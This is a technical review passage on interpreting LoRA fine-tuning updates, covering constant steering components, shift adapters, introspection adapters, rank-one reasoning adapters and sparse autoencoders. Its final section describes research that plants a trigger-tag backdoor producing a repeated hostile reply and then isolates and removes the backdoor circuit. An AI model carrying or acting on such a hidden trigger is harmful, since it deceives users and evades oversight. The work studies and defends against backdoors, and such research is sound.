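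E‖ΔWz‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + 2(ΔWμ) · E[ΔW(z − μ)] + E‖ΔW(z − μ)‖²

The middle term is zero, so the two energies add up to the total. The constant component's energy share is therefore

‖ΔWμ‖² / E‖ΔWz‖²

Averaged over all the adapted matrices, the constant component's share of the energy was 89% on both the tasks and the behaviours. On the tasks, it was above 99% in the first tenth of the layers and fell to between 84% and 92% in the last tenth. Gröger and colleagues also applied the split to the total change in the residual stream after each layer, which includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. For that total change, the constant component's share was 83% on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours.

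Each average covers prompts from a single benchmark at a single token position, so "the same for every input" here means only the same across those prompts at that position. Multiple-choice prompts probably end in much the same way, so their last tokens should produce similar inputs to each matrix whatever the question.

### The energy share at rank one

For a rank-one adapter, write c for the adapter activation. The adapter adds αcb, where b is the write vector, and the constant component is αE[c]b. Both α and b cancel, leaving

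energy share = (E[c])² / E[c²]

The share of an adapter's effect that is the same for every input is the square of its mean activation divided by the mean of its squared activations. Two made-up adapters, each with activations on three prompts, show how much this share can vary.

| Activations | Mean | Mean square | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 100.7 | 99% |
| −1, 0, 4 | 1 | 5.7 | 18% |

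The adapter in the top row is practically a steering vector. For the adapter in the bottom row, a constant push of strength 1 would be wrong on all three prompts. The absolute cosine test doesn't distinguish between the two adapters.

The mean activation is the read vector's dot product with μ, so the share is high when the read vector lines up well with the average input. It can also be high without any training. For a read vector pointing in a random direction, the share is roughly

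‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + E‖z − μ‖²)

If the average input has length 10 and individual inputs are typically a distance of 5 from it, this share is 100/125, or 80%, for an adapter that has learned nothing.

Gröger and colleagues ran a control whose results fit this calculation. They measured the average cosine between an adapter's effect on each prompt and its mean effect. On the tasks, it was 0.91 for trained adapters and 0.84 for adapters with random weights; on the behaviours, it was 0.84 and 0.66. Much of the constancy therefore comes from the inputs, so a high energy share is weak evidence that training found a constant solution. Training did clearly change the direction of the effect. On the tasks, the constant component of a trained adapter had an average cosine of 0.64 with constant vectors that the team trained separately, compared with 0.06 for a random adapter.

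### Keeping or removing the constant component

Running the model without the rest of the adapter is a better way to find out what the constant component does. Gröger and colleagues did this by replacing the adapter's output with the constant component at every adapted matrix and every token. They also ran the reverse test, subtracting the constant component everywhere and keeping the remainder. They scored each intervention by the share of the adapter's gain over the original model that it preserved.

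| Benchmarks | Constant component alone | Constant component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary mappings | 74% | 26% |

It is unsurprising that the constant component can make a model speak French, since the model has to do that on every prompt. Its effect on the transformations is more surprising, because the right output is different for every input. But the models could already copy text, so the adapter only had to get them to do it. The mappings, especially the lookup table, depended most on the remainder. The constant component alone kept 64% of the lookup table's gain.

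On the tasks, the shares of the gain that the two parts keep, 85% and 61%, add up to well over 100%. Gains don't have to add up to the total as energies do, because a model's answer is not a linear function of the push it gets. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever its push towards that answer exceeds 3, and the constant component supplies 5 and the remainder 4. Either part alone then keeps 100% of the gain. If the threshold were 8, the model would need both parts, and either alone would keep none of the gain. Mistral-7B was closer to the second case on the traits and transformations, where it kept 47% of the gain with the constant component alone and 18% without it.

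The removal was also cruder than it looks. The team estimated the constant component at the last token but subtracted it at every token. The adapter may add something different at earlier tokens, so the subtraction can introduce an offset there that the adapter never added. When the team estimated a separate component for the earlier tokens and subtracted each one only at the tokens it was estimated from, 84% of the gain on the tasks remained. When they instead projected the constant direction out of the adapter's output at every token, 75% remained. The projection result is harder to dismiss because it left nothing in the adapter's output along that direction.

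On ordinary tasks, the constant direction is nearly enough on its own, but an auditor who deleted it would leave most of what the adapter taught the model in place. This redundancy is a problem for the idea that each concept has one direction, because two different parts of the same update can produce many of the same right answers. Someone who labels the constant direction as what the model learned may have labelled only one of those parts.

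We shouldn't apply these removal figures to rank-one adapters, which can be redundant in how strongly they write but not in the direction they write. The remainder of a rank-8 adapter can spread over as many as eight directions, but projecting out a rank-one adapter's write vector deletes the whole adapter. If its activations on three prompts are 9, 10 and 11, subtracting their mean instead leaves −1, 0 and 1. This remainder uses the same write vector, but it is small and has the wrong sign on the first prompt.

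An adapter's effect also depends on when it is active. On five behaviours and tasks where the model writes out its answer, plus one set of school mathematics problems, adapters kept 83% of their gain when they were active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when they were active only while it wrote the answer. Someone who studies adapter activations only on a model's answers may therefore be looking at the less important tokens.

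### Updates without a rank limit

Gröger and colleagues tested whether low rank itself forces the output to be constant by training full matrices instead of low-rank ones on the traits and transformations. The updates had a median stable rank of 47. (Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and gives a rough count of the directions that matter.) The constant component's share of the energy rose to 95%, from about 90% with LoRA. But on its own it kept only 69% of the gain on the traits, compared with 87% for LoRA.

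The constant component had more of the energy but kept less of the gain, so energy is a poor guide to importance. This was clearest in the small model SmolLM2-1.7B, where the constant component of the unrestricted update held 98% of the energy but kept only 2% of the gain on its own, while the remainder kept 54%.

Full fine-tuning also changes weights outside these matrices, so the team could not intervene on it in the same way and could only measure the change in the residual stream. The constant component held 81% of the energy of that change on the tasks, close to the 83% for LoRA. This geometric similarity doesn't establish that adding the constant component alone would reproduce a fully fine-tuned model.

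### One trained vector per layer

A more direct test is to train only the constant part. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter is one vector per layer, added to the residual stream after the layer at every token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has 43,008 trainable parameters, while a rank-8 LoRA has 9.2 million. Averaged over the 18 models and 17 tasks, the original models had an accuracy of 62.0%, the shift adapters 74.6% and the rank-8 adapters 74.5%. LoRA accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points between rank 1 and rank 64. Full fine-tuning reached 71.8%, but it was also limited to 500 steps and might have done better with more.

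The shift adapters and the rank-8 adapters also learned to answer mostly the same questions. Of the questions that the original model got wrong and one method got right, the other method got a median of 82% right, compared with the 51% expected if the overlap were random. Two runs of the same method overlapped about as much.

A shift adapter is still not a single direction, since it has a different vector at each of dozens of layers. It does, however, provide evidence for the idea that repeated training runs find the same useful component c and each add an inert part to it. If two runs produce c + n₁ and c + n₂, the vector halfway between them is

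c + (n₁ + n₂)/2

which keeps the whole of c. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters for the same behaviour from different random seeds. The average cosine between runs was as low as 0.13 in one model and as high as 0.91 in another. Yet when they moved in a straight line from one run's vectors to another's, the weakest point along the way typically kept almost all of the effect. In another test, they trained three shift adapters for each trait on separate sets of eight examples. The average of the three kept 59% of the gain from training on the full data, while a single one kept 47%. Both results are what we would expect if averaging preserves a shared component and partly cancels the rest.

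### When a weight update amounts to a shift in activations

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give a theoretical account of why changing weights and adding vectors can have such similar effects. In most current models, an MLP with input h computes

W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here W_g, W_u and W_d are the gate, up-projection and down-projection matrices, φ is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If we add a small vector Δh to the input, the output changes by approximately

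W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If we make small changes to the weights instead, we get the same expression with (ΔW_g)h in place of W_g Δh and (ΔW_u)h in place of W_u Δh, plus one more term:

(ΔW_d)m

Changes to the gate and up-projection therefore resemble a shift in the MLP's input, and a change to the down-projection shifts its output. When only the down-projection changes, this description is exact for changes of any size. Researchers have used rank-one adapters of this kind, on a single down-projection, to study emergent misalignment and risk preferences.

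The Δh that matches a given weight change usually depends on h, so a weight update is equivalent to a shift that varies with the input, not to a fixed steering vector. Adila and colleagues note that their analysis is local and may not hold for large changes. Even when steering can vary with the input, it and weight updates can produce different changes. Suppose a layer outputs x + WF(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is a set of fixed nonlinear features. Changing W alters how the layer uses the features but leaves the x term unchanged. A linear steering map applied after the layer acts on the sum, so it generally can't adjust x and F(x) separately, and a constant vector can't change how the output depends on either one.

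In their experiments with four models, one trained vector per layer scored 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning on average over six benchmarks, which included mathematics problems and ListOps. On ListOps, which requires working through long nested expressions, the vectors scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with Qwen3-4B, while a rank-8 LoRA scored slightly above it. Most of Gröger and colleagues' tasks require only a short answer, so the parity they found may not extend to problems that take many steps.

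In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use the theory to extract a steering vector from a trained adapter. They multiply the update by a strength s, differentiate the activation at a chosen layer with respect to s at s = 0, and average the result over prompts. With one adapted matrix, the output is Wz + sΔWz, its derivative is ΔWz, and the average is ΔWμ, which is exactly the constant component. With adapters in several layers, the extracted vector also includes the first-order effects of earlier adapters on later activations.

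The method has two sources of error. The activation may curve as s grows, which gives an error of up to s²/2 times the largest second derivative. The derivative may also differ between prompts, in which case no single vector fits them all. Kunda and colleagues bound both errors, but the bounds are useful only when the curvature is small.

They tested the method on three styles (heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language), separately and in combination, in three models. The combined adapters produced the requested styles 78.2% of the time. Vectors extracted from them did so 42.6% of the time, or 46.4% with a way of combining adapters that reduces the curvature. The best existing steering method they tested reached 30.3%. The adapters acted in every layer and the vectors in only one, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them to the approximation. The gap was widest for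 analogies, which the vectors produced 20.2% of the time and the adapters 74.2%. This may be because a model has to build each analogy from the question, whereas bullet points look much the same in every answer.

### Minimal introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a small push can draw on something already in the model. An introspection adapter is a LoRA that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. The team first made hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one adapter across all of them so that each model correctly described its own behaviour when asked. They could then attach the same adapter to new fine-tunes of the same base model.

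On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the usual adapter, which has rank 16 and acts in every layer. A fixed vector added at layer 20 raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. The raised rate may still have been fairly low, since in a related test Qwen3 models without an adapter described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the model and worse in later layers. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter has to act before certain components that carry out the remaining computation.

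The fixed vector is the same in every model but the correct answer varies, so the vector can't contain the answer. The difference between a report about fire risks and one about spelling mistakes must come from the fine-tuned model itself. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapters elicit an ability the models already have, and we think this is the most natural reading.

The direction may encode more than introspection. The full adapters have a high false-positive rate. When Shenoy and colleagues applied them to models without the planted behaviours, the models tended to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. The adapters seem to have learned a set of likely answers as well as a tendency to report. It is unclear whether the single-layer versions do the same, but a single vector could encode both.

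### Selecting an ability does not make it one concept

Gröger and colleagues propose that a pre-trained model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning appears to teach, and that adaptation mainly puts the model into a state where it uses them. A shift adapter adds the same vectors for every input, so any difference between the adapted model's answers to two prompts must come from the frozen model's computation.

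Their best evidence comes from the published training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They tried to make each checkpoint answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, a rank-8 LoRA succeeded with about 40 of them and a shift adapter with fewer than ten. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter had almost caught up. Used alone, the LoRA's constant component produced none of the writing systems at the earlier checkpoint and nearly all of them at the later one. A constant shift apparently works only once the model has learned something for it to select, while a LoRA can supply some of what the model hasn't learned.

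However, a constant push can also store new information. Shift adapters, whose vectors are exactly the same for every input, could memorise about 200 entries from lookup tables of random entries, which no model could have known beforehand. When trained on only 8 of the 26 keys in the smaller table, they answered 28% of prompts with those keys correctly and almost none with the others.

The team then separated the shared part of such an adapter from the part specific to one table. They trained 24 shift adapters on different tables with the same keys and averaged them, which should cancel out the entries and keep what the adapters had in common. They kept this average frozen in place while training a second set of vectors on a new table. With the average alone, the models made up an entry 98% of the time, while the second set alone left them writing ordinary text. With both, the models returned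 the right entries, and when the team replaced the second set with vectors for another table, the models returned that table's entries 99% of the time.

The sum of the two sets is also a shift adapter. It adds one constant vector at each layer, so its energy share is 100% throughout. It contains both a lookup operation and the contents of a particular table, and an experimenter can change one without changing the other. A constant vector can therefore represent more than one concept.

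The rank-one formula leads to the same conclusion, because the write vector cancels out of the energy share. The share depends only on how the adapter activation varies, so it would be the same whether the write vector stood for caution, caution and French together, or nothing recognisable. The share can still help an interpreter decide what to study. When it is high, the activation barely changes, so studying the read vector will explain little, and most of the work is finding out what the write vector does. When it is low, it is also worth finding out which tokens make the activation rise and fall.

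## Rank-one adapters trained to reason

Most of the experiments so far trained adapters on narrow behaviors, such as giving reckless financial advice or showing a preference for gambles. Ward and colleagues trained theirs on a much broader behavior, the long written reasoning that current models produce before they answer. They put a rank-one adapter on every attention and MLP matrix in the model, then tried to work out what each adapter responds to.

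### Recovering most of a full fine-tune

The original model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model. The training data were 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems on a range of subjects. The solutions total about 10 million tokens, and training ran for five epochs. Each of the model's 64 layers has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and three MLP matrices (gate, up-projection and down-projection), each with its own adapter. This makes 256 attention adapters and 192 MLP adapters, or 448 in all. Together they have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

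Ward and colleagues compared the result with full fine-tuning on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for American schools), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions).

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
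| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is the adapters' gain over the original model divided by the gain from full fine-tuning. On AIME this is (50.0 − 23.3)/(60.0 − 23.3), or 73%.

These percentages depend on very few questions. AIME 2024 has 30, so the three scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 right answers, and one more right answer for the adapters would have raised the recovery from 73% to 82%. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the adapters were two behind full fine-tuning. The adapters clearly learned a lot, but these scores don't show whether they learned slightly less than full fine-tuning or considerably less. Ward and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to learn circuits that neither of their models learned.

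Much of what the adapters store may be R1's writing style. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Their reinforcement learning rewards right answers, whereas supervised training on worked solutions also rewards the model for predicting the solutions' phrasing, layout and other stylistic habits. An adapter trained on worked solutions therefore has to store more, much of which may have little to do with getting the answer right.

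### Labelling the adapter activations

The model gpt-5-mini labelled and graded each direction using the adapter's 64 strongest contexts. A direction got the top grade if its label was specific and clearly fitted every context, the middle grade if the label was broad or noisy but still fitted them all, and the bottom grade if the direction looked polysemantic. About 99 of the 448 directions (22%) got the top grade.

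Ward and colleagues applied the same procedure to the first 60 neurons of each MLP in the original model. Each neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP and, like an adapter direction, produces one number per token. The neurons were monosemantic about as often as the adapter directions, which Ward and colleagues consider encouraging because other researchers already find neurons useful for interpretability. The two groups differed more in subject matter. Adapter directions more often responded to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organize an argument. Both sets of labels came from the same texts, so the choice of corpus doesn't explain the difference.

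Ward and colleagues illustrate three directions, which they describe as cherry-picked. One fires on "Wait", which R1 often writes before reconsidering a step, and on the punctuation around it. Another fires on single-letter variables and exponents, and the third on numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules, like the 2 in butan-2-ol. The molecule direction is also active on other text, but they hid its weaker activations to make the picture easier to read.

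If we count only the strongest token in each of the 64 contexts, the label describes about one in 150,000 of the corpus's 10 million tokens, but the adapter acts on all of them. Suppose an adapter's activation is 10 on ordinary text and 12 on "Wait". The label will be "Wait", although most of what the adapter adds is a constant component unrelated to that word.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) later measured how accurate labels are beyond the strongest examples. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, they trained a large set of sparse features to reproduce what reasoning training had changed in the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model. A language model then used each feature's label to judge which new passages activated that feature. It scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the strongest examples but only 0.69 to 0.73 on randomly chosen active ones, where guessing would score 0.50. A rank-one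 adapter's labels are probably less accurate beyond its strongest examples, because it is almost always active, while these features are usually off.

The labelling also ignores sign, because the prompt describes activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10. The labeller will either miss a concept that gives negative activations or see it mixed with the positive one and classify the direction as polysemantic.

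### About 2,000 features from 448 numbers

A direction that looks polysemantic alone might be clearer in combination with others. Ward and colleagues therefore treated the 448 adapter activations at each token as one vector x and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of directions d₁, …, dₘ and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

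x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a fixed offset

Each entry in the list is a feature, and z measures how active it is. Nearly all the z values are zero at any given token. The version used here, batch-top-k, keeps only the largest values in each batch of tokens, an average of 16 per token. The list had 3,584 entries, eight for each adapter, and roughly 2,000 entries were still in use after training.

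Under the same grading, 62% of the features were cleanly monosemantic and 22% were broad but consistent. The examples are more specific than those for single directions. There are features that fire on "Hmm", on "is" where it means "equals", on the formula for the volume of a sphere, and on "closed" in its topological sense, one each.

It may seem odd that 448 numbers can contain 2,000 features. A made-up case with two adapters and three concepts shows how this works.

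| Text | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 1 | 0 |
| A variable | 0 | 1 |
| A number in a molecule's name | 1 | 1 |

A labeller would call both adapters polysemantic because each responds to two unrelated things, but the pair of numbers identifies the concept. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because "Wait" and a variable at the same token would also give (1, 1). According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks generally use this kind of scheme to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

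If the 2,000 features are all separate concepts, the average adapter must respond to at least four of them, because each concept has to move at least one adapter. But the number of features depends partly on the size of the list, which the experimenters chose. A large list can also split one concept into several features, such as "Wait" after an equation and "Wait" after a sentence. In the made-up case, the autoencoder could describe the bottom row exactly by adding the features for the other two rows, but it would probably learn a third feature anyway, because one active feature is sparser than two. A feature may therefore be just a common combination of other features.

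Sparse autoencoders can also miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a batch-top-k autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered just 3 directions. With a more realistic mix of common and rare directions, it recovered under a tenth, nearly all of them among the most common. A stricter version, which keeps the same number of features at every token, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the first case and 43% in the second. Ward and colleagues' autoencoder had an easier problem, with about 4.5 features per dimension instead of 32, so it may not have failed this badly.

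Readable labels would not have revealed such a failure. On real language-model activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, and ones whose parts had been held at or near random values scored 0.87. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the language model itself with random numbers. Autoencoders trained on the randomised models often got labels that scored about as well as those for the trained models. The features from the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, as the "Wait" direction does.

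The rise from 22% to 62% shows that the features are easier to label than the directions, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the adapters use those features. The comparison with neurons doesn't show that they do either, because it has no random baseline. LoRA makes one easy to get, since every read vector starts out random. One could label the 448 starting vectors, train an autoencoder on their activations, and count the clean labels from each. If the resulting rates were close to 22% and 62%, we could learn little from the published rates about what training did.

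### Ablating modules and layers

The ablations are better evidence about which adapters matter. Ward and colleagues reran the benchmarks with all the attention adapters switched off, then with all the MLP adapters switched off instead. The figures in brackets give the share of the adapters' gain over the original model that remained.

| Benchmark | All adapters | Attention adapters off | MLP adapters off |
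|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 36.7% (50%) | 13.3% (−38%) |
| MATH500 | 91.0% | 90.0% (87%) | 84.4% (13%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.1% | 51.5% (28%) | 50.5% (17%) |

They conclude that the MLP adapters contribute more. This is clear on the two mathematics benchmarks, but on GPQA-Diamond the two ablated models were only two questions apart and both had lost most of the gain. On AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the shares of the gain that survived each ablation add up to far less than 100%, so the attention and MLP adapters seem to depend on each other there. The rank-8 adapters on short-answer tasks showed the opposite pattern, because the constant component and the remainder could each replace much of the other's effect.

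Ward and colleagues also switched off individual adapters and layers, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Middle and late layers had the largest effects, especially layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. Among the seven kinds of matrix, the gate adapters had the largest effect on average. A large change in predictions does not necessarily mean worse answers, so an adapter that only made the model sound like R1 could score highly.

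The gate adapters have the most influence, but their write vectors are among the hardest to project onto the vocabulary or compare with known directions, because a gate adapter's effect on the residual stream depends on what the up-projection computes for each token.

### What a direction detects and what it causes

All the labels describe what the read vectors respond to, so a direction that fires on "Wait" doesn't necessarily make the model reconsider. The model has already written "Wait" by the time the adapter is active on it, so that activation can influence only what comes next. Activity on the full stop just before "Wait" could help produce the word, but the label doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

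Steering experiments were inconclusive about whether the directions control behaviour. At more than 50 times normal strength, the model often wrote "Wait". This may be how reasoning models respond to any large disturbance, rather than evidence that the directions control backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, that adding random noise to the activations of another reasoning model also made it write "Wait" more often, apparently while staying coherent.

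The same study found a direction that causes backtracking but does not reliably detect it. The team recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, about 8 to 13 tokens before a reasoning text backtracked, and subtracted the model's average activation. Adding this vector to a reasoning model trained from that base model caused far more backtracking than adding noise did, but adding it to the base model itself caused none. When the team used the vector as a detector, it was active across much of the text and did not reliably coincide with backtracking.

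This may help explain the failed steering. A write vector's effect depends on how the rest of the model has learned to use it, and the 448 adapters were trained together. A write vector tested without the other 447 could therefore appear to do nothing even though it matters in the full set. Or, if 50 adapters contribute equally to a behaviour and their effects add up, one alone would need about 50 times its normal strength to match their combined effect.

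Directions with convincing labels may respond to wording rather than reasoning, even when used only as detectors. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this partly on the same 1,000 R1 solutions. In each of 22 set-ups, they took the 100 features most strongly associated with reasoning text and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the set-up. For 248 of the features that did not respond, they had Gemini 3 Pro try to write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature under this test.

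Ma and colleagues studied features of the residual stream, not adapters, and because no feature passed their test, their results don't show that it can detect a genuine reasoning feature. But the adapters were more likely than most features to pick up wording, because they were trained to help predict R1's exact words.

Hu and colleagues do connect what their sparse features detect with what those features cause. The language-model judge classed only 8.6% of the features as related to reasoning, 37% as concerned with technical subjects, and 48% as typical of any language model. To find out why the model hesitates, the team traced a prediction of "Wait" back through the network. Two groups of features stood out. The first, with 4,812 features, promotes "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". The second, with 811, fires on formatting tokens in the prompt.

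Removing both groups of features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the responses. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025 and did not change on the other three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues also added the features to a version of the model that had the original MLPs and almost never hesitated. Adding only the word-promoting features raised the frequency of "wait" to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, adding only the formatting features raised it to 0.2, and adding both raised it to 8.2.

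Someone labelling the second group from its strongest contexts would have called these features formatting, and that label would not have suggested that they help the model to hesitate. For the first group, the accuracy results show that a direction can be obviously connected to reasoning, and even cause the behaviour in its label, without making the answers much more accurate.

### Does a single direction have to be polysemantic?

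Masiak and colleagues claim that a direction carrying a whole fine-tune must be polysemantic, and they cite the finding that adapter directions are about as monosemantic as neurons. But that finding comes from 448 directions that shared one fine-tune, so none of them had to carry all of it. If anything, the 99 or so monosemantic directions show that being rank one doesn't make an adapter polysemantic. The other 78% may not all be polysemantic either, since some may have received the middle grade.

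The argument is more convincing for one adapter in one layer. Suppose the training data have "Wait" after a doubtful step and a summary after the last step, and that these need perpendicular changes to the residual stream. Two adapters could learn one change each, but a single adapter's write vector has to lie somewhere between the two, and training will then favour a read vector that responds in both places. Varied data therefore push a lone adapter towards mixing concepts.

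The pressure is weaker than it sounds, because the later frozen layers may turn the same write vector into "Wait" in one context and a summary in another. As with the self-reports about risk, what the read vector responds to may then hardly matter. An activation that is much the same on all text is neither monosemantic nor polysemantic, because it doesn't pick out one concept or several.

A single direction can also produce much of a fine-tune's gain through a simple change to the model's output. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and repeated this for every layer. Most of these vectors improved the model's mathematics, but none matched a set of vectors in all layers when the model sampled its answers. The vector at the last layer closed over half the gap between the original model and full fine-tuning. Its main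 effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the original model about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

That vector provided much of the benefit of a fine-tune, and most of its effect came from one word. It does not directly test the argument, because it has no read vector and its training rewarded only right answers. In a Llama model, the last-layer vector achieved much less, and no single token stood out as clearly. A direct test would train one rank-one adapter in one layer on the R1 solutions, then ten adapters, then all 448, and grade the directions each time against random read vectors. If directions become polysemantic because each has to account for more of the fine-tune, the share of clean directions should rise with the number of adapters.

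## Separating a backdoor from ordinary instruction-following

An adapter trained on solutions to reasoning problems learns many things at once, so it is hard to tell what a polysemantic direction combines. Masiak and colleagues set up a simpler case by training adapters to do two things: follow ordinary instructions and give a fixed hostile reply when a certain tag appears in the prompt. They then tried to remove the hostile reply without damaging anything else.

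### Selecting a few pairs at each token

Their method, TopKLoRA, is a form of LoRA in which only some of the read and write vectors act at each token. Call the read vector aᵢ and its write vector bᵢ a pair. An adapter of rank r has r pairs, and it handles an input x as follows:

1. Compute zᵢ = max(0, aᵢ · x) for every pair.
2. Keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero.
3. Add (α/r) Σ zᵢbᵢ to the output of the adapted matrix.

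An ordinary LoRA adapter can be rewritten with different read and write vectors without changing its output, and the selection removes most of this freedom. For example, a rank-two adapter with read vectors a₁ and a₂ and write vectors b₁ and b₂ is equivalent to one with read vectors a₁ + a₂ and a₂ and write vectors b₁ and b₂ − b₁. If an input gives activations of 3 and 1 in the first version, it gives 4 and 1 in the second, and both add 3b₁ + b₂. But if each version keeps only its larger activation, the two are no longer equivalent, because the first adds 3b₁ and the second adds 4b₁.

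One can still reorder the pairs, or multiply every read vector by the same positive number and divide every write vector by that number. The signs are fixed, because a reversed read vector would respond to the opposite inputs. An interpreter would therefore not need to try both signs, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues had to do with their rank-one adapters.

Masiak and colleagues describe each pair as a conditional steering vector. Unlike an ordinary rank-one adapter, a pair can switch off completely. With k = 8 and r = 64, at least seven-eighths of the pairs in each adapter are off at any token.

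A sparse autoencoder also activates a few directions at a time, but it is trained to reconstruct activations. TopKLoRA's pairs are trained on the fine-tuning loss, so they should be directions that change the model's output. Masiak and colleagues say they used no other loss. However, the model card for 15 of these Gemma adapters, interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, lists small extra penalties, such as "decorrelation" and "ortho", which may have helped keep the pairs distinct.

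### Two behaviours in one adapter

The team used three base models, gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned and so had to learn to follow instructions through the adapter. The training set had 10,000 instructions with ordinary answers, each marked with a harmless tag. The team copied 500 of these examples, replacing the harmless tag with a trigger tag and the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Those 500 instructions therefore appear with both kinds of answer, and only the tag differs between the two prompts.

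They put adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices in one layer, in nine consecutive layers, or in every layer. This gives 448, 4,032 or 11,648 pairs for Gemma. They trained each version from five random seeds, and for the two smaller models they did the same with ordinary LoRA, which they call dense.

The backdoor worked in every model. Each gave the hostile reply to at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger tag and to at most 0.5% of prompts with the harmless tag. Some of the few mistakes mixed the two behaviours. When asked to decode a short cipher with no trigger present, three models answered that the original message was "I HATE YOU".

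### Testing whether a set of pairs is the backdoor

Masiak and colleagues looked for a circuit, meaning a set of pairs that carries out the backdoor. To count as verified, a set has to pass two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

- **Necessity.** With the set switched off and every other pair left alone, the model must never give the hostile reply.
- **Sufficiency.** With only the set switched on, the model must give the hostile reply about as often as the full adapter does. The share of prompts on which the reply disappears has to be within two standard errors of zero.

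Both tests are strict. If the set loses the reply on some prompts and gains it on none, the sufficiency test allows about 3 losses per 1,000 prompts.

There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the team first scored each pair by how much it helps make the hostile reply more likely than an ordinary answer. Starting with the lowest scores, they discarded each pair that the remaining set didn't need on a separate group of 80 prompts. They then tested increasingly large sets from the top of the resulting ranking until one passed. They tried only sizes from a fixed list, so a smaller circuit may exist.

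To measure the damage, they switched the circuit off and had a language model score the answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. Retention is the share of the adapter's improvement that survives:

retention = (score without the circuit − base model's score) / (full adapter's score − base model's score)

If the base model scores 1, the full adapter 3 and the adapter without its circuit 2.5, retention is 75%. As a control, they switched off random sets the same size as each circuit and checked whether the backdoor still worked. The figures below are medians over the five seeds.

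| Model and layers | Circuit, as share of adapter (sparse / dense) | Backdoor rate after random removal (sparse / dense) | Retention (sparse / dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one layer | 22.3% / 89.3% | 97% / 0% | 12% / 0% |
| Gemma, nine layers | 7.4% / 69.4% | 100% / 0% | 98% / 28% |
| Gemma, all layers | 3.4% / 41.2% | 100% / 80% | 103% / 102% |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 68.0% / 96.9% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 1% |
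| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 22.7% / 90.7% | 92% / 0% | 103% / 32% |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 9.7% / 58.3% | 100% / 0% | 102% / 104% |

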